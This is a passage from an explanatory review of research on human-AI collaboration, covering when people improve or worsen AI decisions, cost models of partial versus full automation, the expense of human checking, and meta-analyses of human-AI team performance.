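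Calibration sounds like enough, but a small example shows why it isn't. Suppose a doctor and an AI assess the same 150 patients:

| Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients | Actually ill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives 100 patients a 90% chance of being ill, and 90 of them are. The doctor gives the other 50 a 40% chance, and 20 of them are ill. The AI has the same record. If each calls a patient ill whenever the estimate is above 50%, each is correct for 120 of the 150 patients, or 80%.

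If the team followed whoever was more confident when they disagreed, it would do worse than either member alone. An estimate of 90% is further from even odds than one of 40%, so the team would call all 20 disputed patients ill and be wrong every time. It would get 110 patients right (73%). Averaging the two estimates gives 65% for the disputed patients and produces the same mistakes.

Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Any fixed rule that turns the members' probabilities into a yes or a no is less accurate than the team's least accurate member in some situation, unless the rule essentially always follows the same member. Nobody can rule out such situations without knowing more, but the theorem does not show that they are common.

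The one exception is when a calibrated member is completely certain, because that member is then always right and the team can safely follow them. A hospital could therefore let the AI decide and allow the doctor to override only obvious errors, or the reverse. Being 95% sure is not enough, because a calibrated doctor who is 95% sure may be right far less often than that when the AI disagrees.

Otherwise the team needs either to know that its members' errors are independent, as the formula for pairs of people judging faint displays assumed, or to have records of which outcomes followed each combination of the two members' estimates. In the example, a team with such records would see that disputed patients were always healthy. Calling them healthy would make the team right about 130 patients (87%), well above either member.

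### When each side is better at different cases

Records are useful only if they contain a pattern worth exploiting. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) work out what that pattern has to look like. They sort cases into types and assume that the team's error on each type falls between the human's and the algorithm's, nearer to whichever the person relies on more.

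In their main example, doctors and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.50. Patients are of two equally common types. The table shows two ways these averages could arise. In both, the doctors rely on their own judgement to the same degree.

| | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on doctor | Team's error |
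| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small differences, type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 25% | 0.51 |
| Small differences, type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 75% | 0.54 |
| Large differences, type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Large differences, type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |

With small differences, the team averages 0.53 and the algorithm alone does better. With large differences, the team averages 0.45 and outperforms both the doctor and the algorithm alone. The team improves because the doctor's strengths are more concentrated. The doctor is no more skilled on average and no better at deciding when to trust the algorithm.

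In general, a team beats the algorithm alone if the human's error minus the algorithm's, multiplied by the weight on the human, averages less than zero across cases. The doctor's weighted gains on some types of case must therefore exceed the weighted losses on others. In the example with small differences, the doctor beats the algorithm by only 0.15 grades on type 2, which doesn't make up for trailing it by 0.65 on type 1. If the doctor put 90% of the weight on their own judgement for type 1 and 10% for type 2, the team's error would rise further, to 0.79.

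So the team can't beat the algorithm if the algorithm is at least as good as the person on every type of case, or if the person gives the algorithm the same weight every time. The team can win even when the same cases are harder for both, as blurred scans may be, if accuracy falls much more for one than for the other.

Their result also raises a fairness problem. A team can outperform both the doctor and the algorithm only if the algorithm is no better than the doctor for some type of patient. Involving the algorithm doesn't help those patients and usually increases the error for them. In the example with large differences, the error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the team.

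In Amin and colleagues' model, a person can improve accuracy even when the algorithm is better everywhere. An AI with a precision of 1.05 is better than the person on every case, yet the team still beats it because averaging two partly independent estimates cancels some of their errors. Donahue and colleagues assume that no such cancellation occurs. Their condition fits best where somebody has to choose between two answers, such as two diagnoses, while Amin and colleagues' model fits best where the two estimates can be averaged.

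### Choosing which cases to automate

If the human and the machine are better at different cases, the simplest way to benefit is to delegate each case to the better one. This avoids double counting because two opinions are never combined, but it also loses the benefit of combining them. In the rare-disease example, where treatment requires both flags, delegation would identify nobody to treat.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, give a method for deciding which cases to automate. It requires estimating one curve from data, *V*(*x*), how often people classify a case correctly after seeing that the AI puts the chance of "true" at *x*. If the AI decides by itself, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer automates the case when that probability is higher than *V*(*x*) and otherwise gives it to a person. The method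 does not require a theory of why people make mistakes, because the curve already includes the effects of overconfidence, distrust and laziness.

They tested it on fact-checking. Online participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with payment for accuracy and permission to search the web. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. A first group of about 1,500 people supplied the curve. When the AI was at 50%, and so no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people who saw its estimate did worse than they would have done by simply following it. The best policy was therefore to automate the cases outside that range. A second group of 2,000 people then tried out several policies:

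| Who decides | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| People without AI help, every case | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate, every case | 72.3% |
| AI alone, every case | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without help | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% |

When people decided every case with the AI's help, they did better than people alone but not better than the AI alone, as in the hotel-review experiment. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, the combination scored 1.6 points above the AI alone. Nearly all of that gain came from dividing the cases this way. Showing people the AI's estimate on their cases added only 0.2 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

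The misuse in this experiment was mostly overconfidence. In the first group, 29% of the statements people called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised assisted accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added 0.1. Overconfidence also undermines the one safe form of collaboration that Peng and colleagues identified, letting people override the AI when they are certain, because it is safe only if people who feel certain are right.

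An August 2026 revision includes an analysis of a much better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly by itself. The best policy would still send 13.9% of cases to people, but it would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over full automation. Most of those cases lie near the edge of the range in which people do better, so their advantage is small. If people saw the AI's estimate and decided every case themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

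These figures are predictions that combine the new model's estimates with how people responded to AI estimates in 2024. People with better search tools might do better now. The participants were also members of the public who spent about 47 seconds on each statement, so the result is weak evidence about professional fact-checkers.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Agarwal and colleagues note that this assumption usually fails when the person and the AI share evidence, which is the situation Amin and colleagues study. In fact-checking, people and the AI shared little evidence. The correlation between people's unaided estimates and the AI's was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The method's predictions for the second group were all within 1.6 to 2 points of the results. The method would need a separate test in work such as reading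 scans, where the person and the AI look at the same image.

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Greenwood and colleagues, which finds that the best AI to delegate to is not always the one that performs best alone. An AI does not need to be good at the kinds of cases it will never receive. The paper also describes work by Tan and colleagues, which derives a rule for when to call in a human reviewer if human effort is limited, and applies it to peer review of scientific papers.

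### Advice that stops people looking

All these models except the last treat what the person knows as fixed. The last model's curve includes changes in effort but doesn't explain them. In practice, a doctor who reads an AI's assessment can still order a test, but may decide not to. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true.

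*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a decision-maker who reasons perfectly and knows how reliable the AI is, which rules out correlation neglect and overconfidence. After seeing the AI's advice, this person gathers more information only as long as it is worth the effort.

In one example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth +1 for the 30% of patients with a mild illness, +3 for the 10% with a severe one, and −3 for the remaining 60%, whom it harms. Without an AI, the doctor runs tests and achieves an average benefit of 0.364 per patient, using 0.244 in effort. Now suppose an AI identifies every severe case without error. Among the other patients, a test can at best find a mild illness, and the +1 from treating it no longer justifies the effort. The doctor therefore stops testing and treats only the severe cases, for an average benefit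 of 0.1 × 3 = 0.300 per patient.

The average benefit falls 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300, even though the AI made no mistakes. Patients with mild illness lose because the tests previously detected some of their cases. The doctor is better off once the saved effort is counted, and so has no reason to object. An AI acting alone on its own flag would also score 0.300, so the doctor, who did better than this before the AI arrived, now adds nothing.

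Chen and colleagues prove that such harm can't occur when there are only two possible states of the world, such as ill and healthy, however many treatments are available. Many experiments on AI assistance use yes-or-no questions, so they would not show the effect. With three or more states, improving the AI can make decisions worse before it makes them better. Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations record how often people order tests, review files and check sources after getting AI advice, as well as whether the final decisions are right.

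An AI can keep people looking at the evidence by pointing to it instead of giving an answer. In Guo and Spiess's model, an algorithm with access to the whole file selects a few facts for the person to consider. They simulated this with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, with the person estimating each home's price from the facts shown. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the error by more than half compared with always showing the same ones, and also led to less error than showing all 43.

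This helps a person who has to make the decision, but it doesn't show that a person should make it. In the main version of the model, the algorithm sees everything the person sees and has the same goal, so it could decide by itself. In an extension, Guo and Spiess consider a person who knows something the algorithm doesn't.

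## Models of cost: why firms may stop short of full automation

The models of accuracy leave out what each arrangement costs. A firm might find that a person and an AI together make the fewest mistakes and still run the AI alone, because it saves more in salaries than it loses through the extra mistakes. It might also keep people on work that an AI could do unaided, because a system that capable would cost more than their wages. Economists who model this choice have mostly studied the second possibility.

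### The price of near-perfect accuracy

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats automation as a matter of degree. In its model, a system does part of the work and people finish the rest. The firm pays for both and chooses how accurate a system to build so as to minimize the total cost.

To estimate how much labour an AI of a given accuracy saves, the model measures work by how much uncertainty it removes. Suppose a biologist has to decide which of eight equally likely species a photograph shows. That takes three yes-or-no questions, since each one halves the possibilities. An AI that narrows the eight species to two leaves one question, so it has done two thirds of the work, and the model assumes the biologist's time falls by two thirds. Full automation means the AI leaves no more uncertainty than a human worker normally does.

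Further gains in accuracy require steeply more data and computation as accuracy nears its maximum. Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories, and fitted a curve to the 4,000 results. For a task with two categories, they estimate that a small system replaces 80.4% of the labour and a medium one 91.1%. To gain those 11 percentage points, the medium system needs four times as many images and about 100 times as much computation for training. With 500 categories, the same increase in images and computation raises the share from 35.1% to 75.1%.

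A made-up example shows why a firm might automate only part of a task. The firm pays $100,000 a year for a visual task, and the cost of building a system rises faster and faster with the share of the work it can do. For simplicity, the example assumes that running the system costs nothing.

| Share of work the AI does | Cost of the system | Total for one firm | Total per firm if 20 firms share the system |
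| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | $20,000 | $40,000 | $21,000 |
| 90% | $40,000 | $50,000 | $12,000 |
| 100% | $150,000 | $150,000 | $7,500 |

A single firm does best with the 80% system. Going from 90% to 100% automation would save it $10,000 in wages but cost $110,000. Twenty firms together would save $200,000 in wages from the same step, so full automation is cheapest for them.

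Li and colleagues applied this reasoning to 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting baggage, in 263 US occupations. To estimate how accurate workers are now, they asked 3,778 people in late 2023 how often workers make mistakes at these tasks, so the error rates are impressions. They call these people domain experts, but recruited them through the online survey platform Prolific and required only two years of work experience and familiarity with the occupation. They used GPT-4o to estimate how many separate judgements each task involves, and five researchers checked its answers.

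If every firm had to build its own systems, automation would be cost-effective for 10.8% of this visual labour, measured by wages. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 points of that and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are too small to recover the cost. If all the firms in an industry group shared each system, the proportion of labour worth automating would rise to 96.7%. If the whole economy shared each system, it would be 99.6%, with full automation accounting for 95.8 points.

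Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome even in the long run. Their figures support this when firms build systems separately, but favor full automation when firms share them. They treat sharing across the whole economy as an upper limit and note that few companies yet sell industry-specific AI services. But AI companies already sell the same general-purpose language models to anyone who pays, so that market looks more like the shared case.

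Task complexity also affects how far firms automate. In the model, with sharing within each industry group, firms automate about 24% of airport security screeners' working time, almost all of it fully, because screeners' visual judgements involve few categories. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on visual tasks with over 250 categories, and firms automate less than half of that, all of it partially. Expert judgement often resembles the zoologists' work.

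The estimates are less informative about capability-critical work. Li and colleagues count only the wages saved and give no value to accuracy beyond what workers achieve now, although a cancer clinic might pay a great deal for it. They also assume that AI and human work are perfect substitutes, so their model includes no losses from double counting or misplaced trust when a person takes over from the AI. "Full automation" here covers only the visual part of a task, so a truck driver whose vehicle inspection is "fully automated" still has to listen to the engine.

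### When one bad step spoils the result

In some work, doing one part well cannot make up for doing another part badly. The economist Michael Kremer modeled such work in 1993 with his O-ring theory, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, output depends on the quality of every step, multiplied together. If quality means the chance that a step goes right, and one failure ruins the whole, the chance of a good result is the chance of success at each step multiplied together.

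The table shows a job with five steps.

| Who does the first four steps | Who does the fifth | Chance of a good result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person (0.95 each) | Person (0.95) | 0.774 |
| Machine (0.99 each) | Person (0.95) | 0.913 |
| Machine (0.99 each) | Machine (0.90) | 0.865 |
| Machine (0.99 each) | Machine (0.99) | 0.951 |

If the machine's success rate on the fifth step is only 0.90, the firm gets better results by keeping the person on that step. If the machine's rate there is also 0.99, keeping the person lowers the chance of a good result by almost four percentage points. The person's success rate on the other four steps does not affect the choice.

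Automating the first four steps makes the person's skill on the fifth more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor making this point about the O-ring model in 2015. Raising the person's reliability on the fifth step by one point improves the final result by 0.81 points when the person does all five steps, and by 0.96 points when the machine does the other four. But in this model a better machine on the fifth step would have the same extra value, so the result is not a reason to prefer a human there.

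Cost makes the condition for keeping the person stricter. If a good result is worth $1,000, using the person at 0.95 instead of the machine at 0.90 adds about $48 per job. The firm should keep the person only if the extra cost of using them for that step is below $48. If the machine improves to 0.94, the person adds only about $10, and a firm might reasonably use the machine instead.

A person at the end of the chain may also notice earlier errors, which the simple model rules out. In this example, the machines would still be slightly more reliable alone, at 0.951, than with a person who caught and repaired every earlier error but did the fifth step at 0.95, for a total of 0.950. Catching errors helps more when the earlier steps are less reliable. If the machines managed 0.90 on all five steps, they would get a good result only 59% of the time, and a person at the fifth step who caught and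 repaired half of the earlier failures would raise that to about 79%.

### Doing fewer things better

The person's reliability might also rise once machines take over the other steps. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models this effect, which it calls the focus mechanism. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, and the qualities of the tasks multiply together. When a machine takes one task, the worker has more time for the others. *The Last Ten Per Cent* (Gans) gives the example of a radiologist who no longer sorts routine scans and can spend longer combining the evidence in a difficult case.

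The algebra, as set out by aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, makes the quality of a task proportional to the hours spent on it. Let *q* be the quality the worker achieves on each of *n* tasks when dividing time equally. If machines of quality θ take over *k* of them, output rises when

θ > *q* × ((*n* − *k*)/*n*)^((*n* − *k*)/*k*)

If machines take four of a job's five tasks, the right-hand side is about 0.67*q*. Output then rises even if the machines are only about two thirds as good as the worker was, because the worker now has five times as long for the last task. By the same algebra, automating the last task too raises output only if the machine is more than five times as good as the worker originally was.

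That threshold is high because quality in the model can grow without limit. A doctor who reads 95% of scans correctly can't become five times as accurate. Suppose the extra time lifts the person in the O-ring example from 0.95 to 0.98 on the fifth step. The chance of a good result rises to 0.941, and a machine now has to beat 0.98, rather than 0.95, to improve on it. The focus mechanism can therefore delay the point at which full automation gives better results, but not by much in work that already has few errors.

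Dropping routine tasks could also make workers worse at the rest. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford, models a workplace where doing one task makes people more productive at related ones. Workers therefore keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, and automating the first few tasks in a related group adds little or nothing to output. The gains come once machines can do the rest of the group. If radiologists stay good at reading difficult scans by reading ordinary ones, automating the ordinary scans would erode that skill, an effect the focus mechanism leaves out.

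Raising output and cutting costs can also require different decisions about automation. A firm has to employ somebody as long as a person does even one task. aleximas points out that a firm that spends $10 million to automate one task out of twenty still needs a worker for the other nineteen, whereas spending the same amount to automate the last remaining task removes the job and its wages. So the firm has the most reason to automate a task when it is the only one left, even though the worker is by then concentrating on it fully. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may automate tasks in bundles even when the machines improve smoothly. People could therefore seem to become more valuable for a long time before firms suddenly switch to full automation.

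### A person who keeps the others working

Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, give a reason other than skill for keeping a human worker. In their model, three workers do their tasks in sequence. The manager sees only whether the project succeeds, but each worker can see whether the previous one made an effort. If the first worker slacks off, the second does too, and then so does the third. Fear of setting off this chain leads the first worker to make an effort, so the manager can pay less to get everyone to work.

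If an AI replaces the middle of three workers in sequence, it works regardless of what the first worker does, so slacking by the first no longer leads the third to slack. The manager would then have to pay the first worker more to keep them working, so the cheapest policy never replaces the middle worker. It replaces the first or last worker at random, choosing the last more often, and sometimes leaves the AI idle so that workers can't be sure whether it is there.

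In an extension of the model, the manager would prefer an AI that can slack off, because it could pass the threat along. The middle worker is therefore valuable because they can respond by slacking off, an ability that a designer could in principle build into a machine. The model also lets the manager replace at most one worker and assumes that AI costs as much as human effort. An all-AI team would have nobody to motivate and, under the model's assumptions, would generally be cheaper. The result can help a firm decide where to put one AI in a human team, but it is not a reason to prefer that team to full automation.

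### Cheaper AI, bigger bills

All these thresholds move as prices change. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) matched AI prices between April 2024 and November 2025 with scores on tests of science, mathematics and programming. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Better algorithms cut prices by a factor of about 3 a year and better hardware by a factor of about 1.3, according to figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

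If every system in the visual-task example became five times cheaper each year, the lone firm's best choice would move from 80% to 90% automation after one year and to full automation, at $6,000, after two. Partial automation would then last a couple of years. The cost of real systems of the kind Li and colleagues describe would probably fall more slowly, since much of it is engineers' pay and the expense of collecting training images, which cheaper computing does not reduce.

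By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues find that running the best available models on these tests became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were bigger and did more reasoning per question. The falling price of a fixed standard of performance benefits firms that need only that standard, such as competent sorting of invoices, but a firm doing capability-critical work wants the best answer available and may face a rising price. Even so, a bill that rises tenfold from a few cents is still small compared with an expert's hourly fee.

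Some companies already spend heavily on AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Uber used up its AI budget for the year in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Tech Brew (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that some software companies spend about 10% as much on AI as on their engineers. In *AI can cost more than human workers now* (Axios, 2026), Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, says that computing costs his team far more than its employees do, but his team works on deep learning, so it isn't typical. Total spending also depends on both the price of each task and the number of tasks, and firms tend to use more AI as it gets cheaper. These totals therefore don't show whether a person would have done the same work for less. Trials on office tasks measure that directly.

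### What checking costs

A firm that keeps a person to check the AI's work pays for that person's time whether or not the work contains errors. Suppose an AI writes a report for $50 and an expert spends an hour checking it for $100. If the AI's price falls to $10, the total falls from $150 to $110 and checking makes up 91% of it, so nearly all further savings would have to come from spending less on checking.

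Whether the check is worth $100 depends on how many errors it prevents and what they would have cost. If the AI makes a serious error in one report out of 50 and the expert catches half of them, the firm spends $10,000 on checking 100 reports to prevent one error. The check pays for itself if the average error does more than $10,000 of damage. If the AI improves to one error in 500, that threshold rises to $100,000. This calculation still overstates the value of the check because it ignores correct reports that the reviewer makes worse, a possibility central to the models of accuracy.

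A firm can save on checking by looking only at the end of a series of AI steps. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, describe a data scientist whose AI finds the data, analyses it and drafts a report. If the data scientist checks only the draft, the expected checking time is

time for one check ÷ (chance that every step in the series succeeds)

because each failure means running the series and checking it again. Say that one check takes 10 minutes and that the AI succeeds at finding data 95% of the time, at the analysis 70% and at the draft 95%. A single check at the end takes about 16 minutes on average. Now suppose the data scientist could do the analysis by hand in 12 minutes. Looked at separately, this beats using the AI, which would take 10/0.70 = 14 minutes. But doing it by hand splits the series, so the data has to be checked before the analysis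 and the draft after it, and the total comes to 33 minutes. The firm gives the analysis to the AI although the person is better at it.

A single check at the end saves time only if the AI is reliable enough. If each of the three steps succeeded only half the time, one check at the end would take 80 minutes on average, while three separate checks would take 60. As AI improves, the cheapest arrangement therefore has longer series of AI steps and fewer human checks. Demirer and colleagues found patterns consistent with this in data on how people use Anthropic's Claude, where the steps that AI performs tend to be next to each other in a job's workflow. However, their model assumes that a person checking the final output always recognises a failure. In practice, someone who sees only a well-written report may approve it even if it rests on the wrong data.

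Software can take over part of the checking. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), having a model check every step of a coding agent's work made a run cost 2.1 to 3.9 times as much as an unchecked one. Checking came close to paying for itself only when it was rare or when it shortened the agent's work enough. If the same ratio held for the $10 report, checking every step would add $11 to $29, compared with $100 for the expert. The expert would have to catch enough errors that the software missed to justify the extra cost.

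Firms can also overestimate how much they save by automating routine cases and leaving only the exceptions to people. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) notes that a high success rate on routine cases does not show how much work the remaining cases take. If an AI handles 90% of cases but the other 10% used to take 40% of staff time, it frees at most 60% of that time, minus the time spent checking its work. This is a reason to expect firms to keep staff longer than the share of automated cases suggests, though AI may later handle the remaining cases too.

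Maintaining staff's ability to check work is a further expense, and a firm that relies on good automated checks has less reason to pay it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) shows in a model that, under fairly general conditions, better routine checks lower an organisation's expected costs and also lead it to invest less in its staff's ability to find errors. If the automated checker later breaks down, the organisation catches fewer errors than it would have with a worse checker and staff who had stayed in practice.

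## What hundreds of experiments show when pooled

The models show how a person could improve an AI's results or make them worse, but not which happens more often. A single experiment can't settle that either, because it covers only one or a few tasks, AIs and groups of people. Meta-analyses combine many experiments by converting accuracy, error rates, completion times and quality ratings to a common scale.

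The usual scale is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, teams that average 5 points more than people alone have a *g* of 0.5, which is conventionally considered a medium effect.

### People, AI and teams

Vaccaro and colleagues published the first large synthesis in 2024. From 5,126 search results, they kept 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two as a team. These papers described 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which yielded 370 effect sizes.

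On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). The teams therefore showed augmentation but not synergy, which would require beating both. An earlier draft called the first result "weak synergy". One referee objected, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that when a strong AI helps a weaker person, only the person benefits, and that Google and Word help people in the same way. Vaccaro and colleagues then renamed the result augmentation.

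Testing whether removing the human would improve the result requires comparing the team with the AI alone. Neither figure does this, but the paper's supplement does. Teams scored slightly higher than the AI alone (*g* = 0.30), but the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62, so the difference could be due to chance. The data do not show that the AI alone usually won, though readers could easily get that impression from the study's press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), which reported that teams did not surpass AI working on its own.

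The average of 0.30 also combines two very different sets of results. Another referee pointed out that pooling all the experiments hides whether the human or the machine was better alone, so Vaccaro and colleagues added separate analyses.

| Comparison | All 370 effects | AI better alone (249) | People better alone (121) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
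| Team against AI alone | 0.30 | −0.53 | 2.20 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.46 |

(Where the AI was better alone, the last two rows make the same comparison. They differ slightly because each comes from its own statistical model.)

In experiments where people working alone outperformed the AI, the team beat the AI by a very wide margin, but accuracy would not be a reason to fully automate that work. Organisations usually consider removing the human when the AI is the stronger of the two. In experiments where the AI was stronger, including a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation.

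Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation is that people give their own opinion a lot of weight whether or not they are better than the AI. This does little harm when they are better but lowers accuracy when they are worse. The overconfidence in the fact-checking experiment fits this explanation. Because the person nearly always made the final decision, either explanation could account for the result. If people misjudge when to trust the AI, they need to learn where it fails, but if they give their own opinion too much weight, telling them to defer more often would help.

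### Deciding and creating

The kind of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people chose among options or gave a number, the team did worse than its better member (*g* = −0.27, from 336 effects). In creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as text or an image, the team did better (*g* = 0.19, from 34 effects). The gain in creation tasks is not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation suits teams because it mixes work that needs human insight with routine work that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

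Teams may have done better on creation tasks partly because AI was weak at them at the time. In these experiments, teams beat people alone by 0.52 and the AI alone by 1.07, which suggests people were generally better than the AI. Teams tended to achieve synergy wherever people were better, so the creative nature of the tasks may not have been the reason they did so here. In the one summarising experiment that the supplement describes, people alone wrote the best summaries, with a quality score of 5.8 out of 7, against 5.5 for the team and 4.7 for the AI. MIT Sloan, however, gives summarising social media posts as a task at which teams were often better than either member.

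Teams with older kinds of AI did worst. The effect was −0.59 for simple statistical models and −0.02 for deep learning, which includes today's language models. It also rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.11 in papers from 2023. A reader in 2024 could reasonably have expected generative AI to bring synergy.

### An update run by AI agents

It had not done so by October 2026, when Vaccaro and colleagues released *AutoAnalysis*, which covers experiments with generative AI and shares almost no papers with the earlier study. Across 1,955 effects from 420 papers, teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61). On the 171 effects that also had a score for the AI alone, teams again did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

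AI agents did most of the work of finding papers and extracting their data. Vaccaro and colleagues gave them an initial set of 1,759 papers from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. Whenever a paper qualified, an agent looked up all its references and every paper that cited it, which eventually produced 15,495 records. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol screened the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. GPT-6 Astra then read the full papers it could find, accepted 420, and extracted the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants. The system repeats the search on a schedule, so the results on its website change as new papers appear.

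Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers themselves at each of three stages, which they call a sanity check. They also had a model from another company, Claude Fable 5.1, audit 30 randomly chosen papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, where the disagreements arose because it could not open the text. It found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. But with only 30 papers, as many as one paper in ten could still contain an error, and both models could have made the same mistake.

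Earlier models were less dependable at this work. Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, discusses a 2025 test in which eight language models took a combined total of less than an hour to extract hundreds of thousands of data points. A human coder would have needed an estimated 6,500 hours or more. The models' accuracy ranged from high to low depending on what they extracted. The models behind *AutoAnalysis* are much newer, but a larger audit would still be worthwhile.

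The synergy result comes from just 54 experiments. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight with unusual results, the loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained significant, so the loss for generative AI is probably similar in size to the earlier one. The gain over people alone may be overstated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. This often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

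The paper lists the direct comparison between the team and the AI alone as a secondary outcome but gives no figure for it. The figure should be no worse than about −0.35, the result for the team against the better of the person or the AI alone, because the AI alone can't score higher than the better of the two. It could be higher, as it was in 2024, when the team scored −0.23 against the better of the two and 0.30 against the AI alone. The −0.35 is therefore not the average loss in performance from adding a person to an AI.

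Division of labour, in which the person and the AI handle different parts of the work, is the only feature linked to more synergy in the update (p = 0.031). The 2024 data had only four effects of this kind, which averaged 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In one of those experiments, therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess patients' movements, and the team was right 93% of the time, against 87% for the AI alone and 75% for the therapists alone. In another, an AI kept the images it was predicted to classify better than a person would and passed the rest to a person. That team scored 84%, against 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone.

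This evidence is promising but weak. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. If ten independent features had no effect, there would still be a 27% chance that at least one would look as strong as division of labour does. The experiments also weren't randomly assigned to divide the work. Researchers may divide a task mainly when they already know what people and the AI each do well, and the gain could come from that knowledge or from the kinds of task that are easy to split. Testing whether dividing the work causes the gain would require giving the same people and the same AI the same task, with and without a division of labour.

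### How the better-of-two baseline works against teams

Comparing a team with the better of two measured scores makes the team look worse than it is. Suppose people alone, the AI alone and the team would each get 80% right over an unlimited number of cases. The test is short, so each score comes out either 5 points too high or 5 points too low, with equal probability. The human and AI scores can then combine in four equally likely ways.

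| People alone | AI alone | Better of the two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | 85% | 85% |
| 85% | 75% | 85% |
| 85% | 85% | 85% |

The better score averages 82.5%, while the team's score averages 80%. Anyone who pooled many such experiments would conclude that teams lose 2.5 points, even though all three are equally good. The gap appears because the baseline is the higher of two scores, either of which could be lucky, while the team has only one score. OnlineStatBook's *Regression Toward the Mean* explains that high scorers tend to be above average in both skill and luck, so part of a high score usually disappears on a second test. The comparison between the Winter Survival groups and their best members had the same problem, because the best members were also identified after the scores were known.

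The bias disappears when one side is clearly better. If the AI's true accuracy were 92%, it would score 87% or 97% and always beat the people, who would score 75% or 85%. The better score would then average exactly 92%.

By a rough calculation, with 50 people in each group, chance differences between participants would lower the pooled *g* by at most about 0.08, or about a third of the −0.23 found in 2024. The effect would be that large only if people and the AI were equally good in every experiment. Short tests add noise too. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some experiments measured accuracy on 500 cases and others on as few as 15, and that their model does not account for this. An AI that is right 80% of the time will typically score about 10 percentage points too high or too low on a test of 15 cases, compared with 2 points on 500. Some of that noise cancels out when everyone judges the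 same cases, since an easy set raises all the scores. The bias probably explains part of the average loss, but it is unlikely to explain most of the loss where the AI was much better than people.

Short tests can also make a team look better than it is. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice on two sentiment tasks and one logical reasoning task. The original analysis found that teams beat both people alone and the AI alone. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a random sample of all those the researchers could have asked, the team's advantage over its better member held up for sentiment but not for logical reasoning, where it may have depended on the particular questions.

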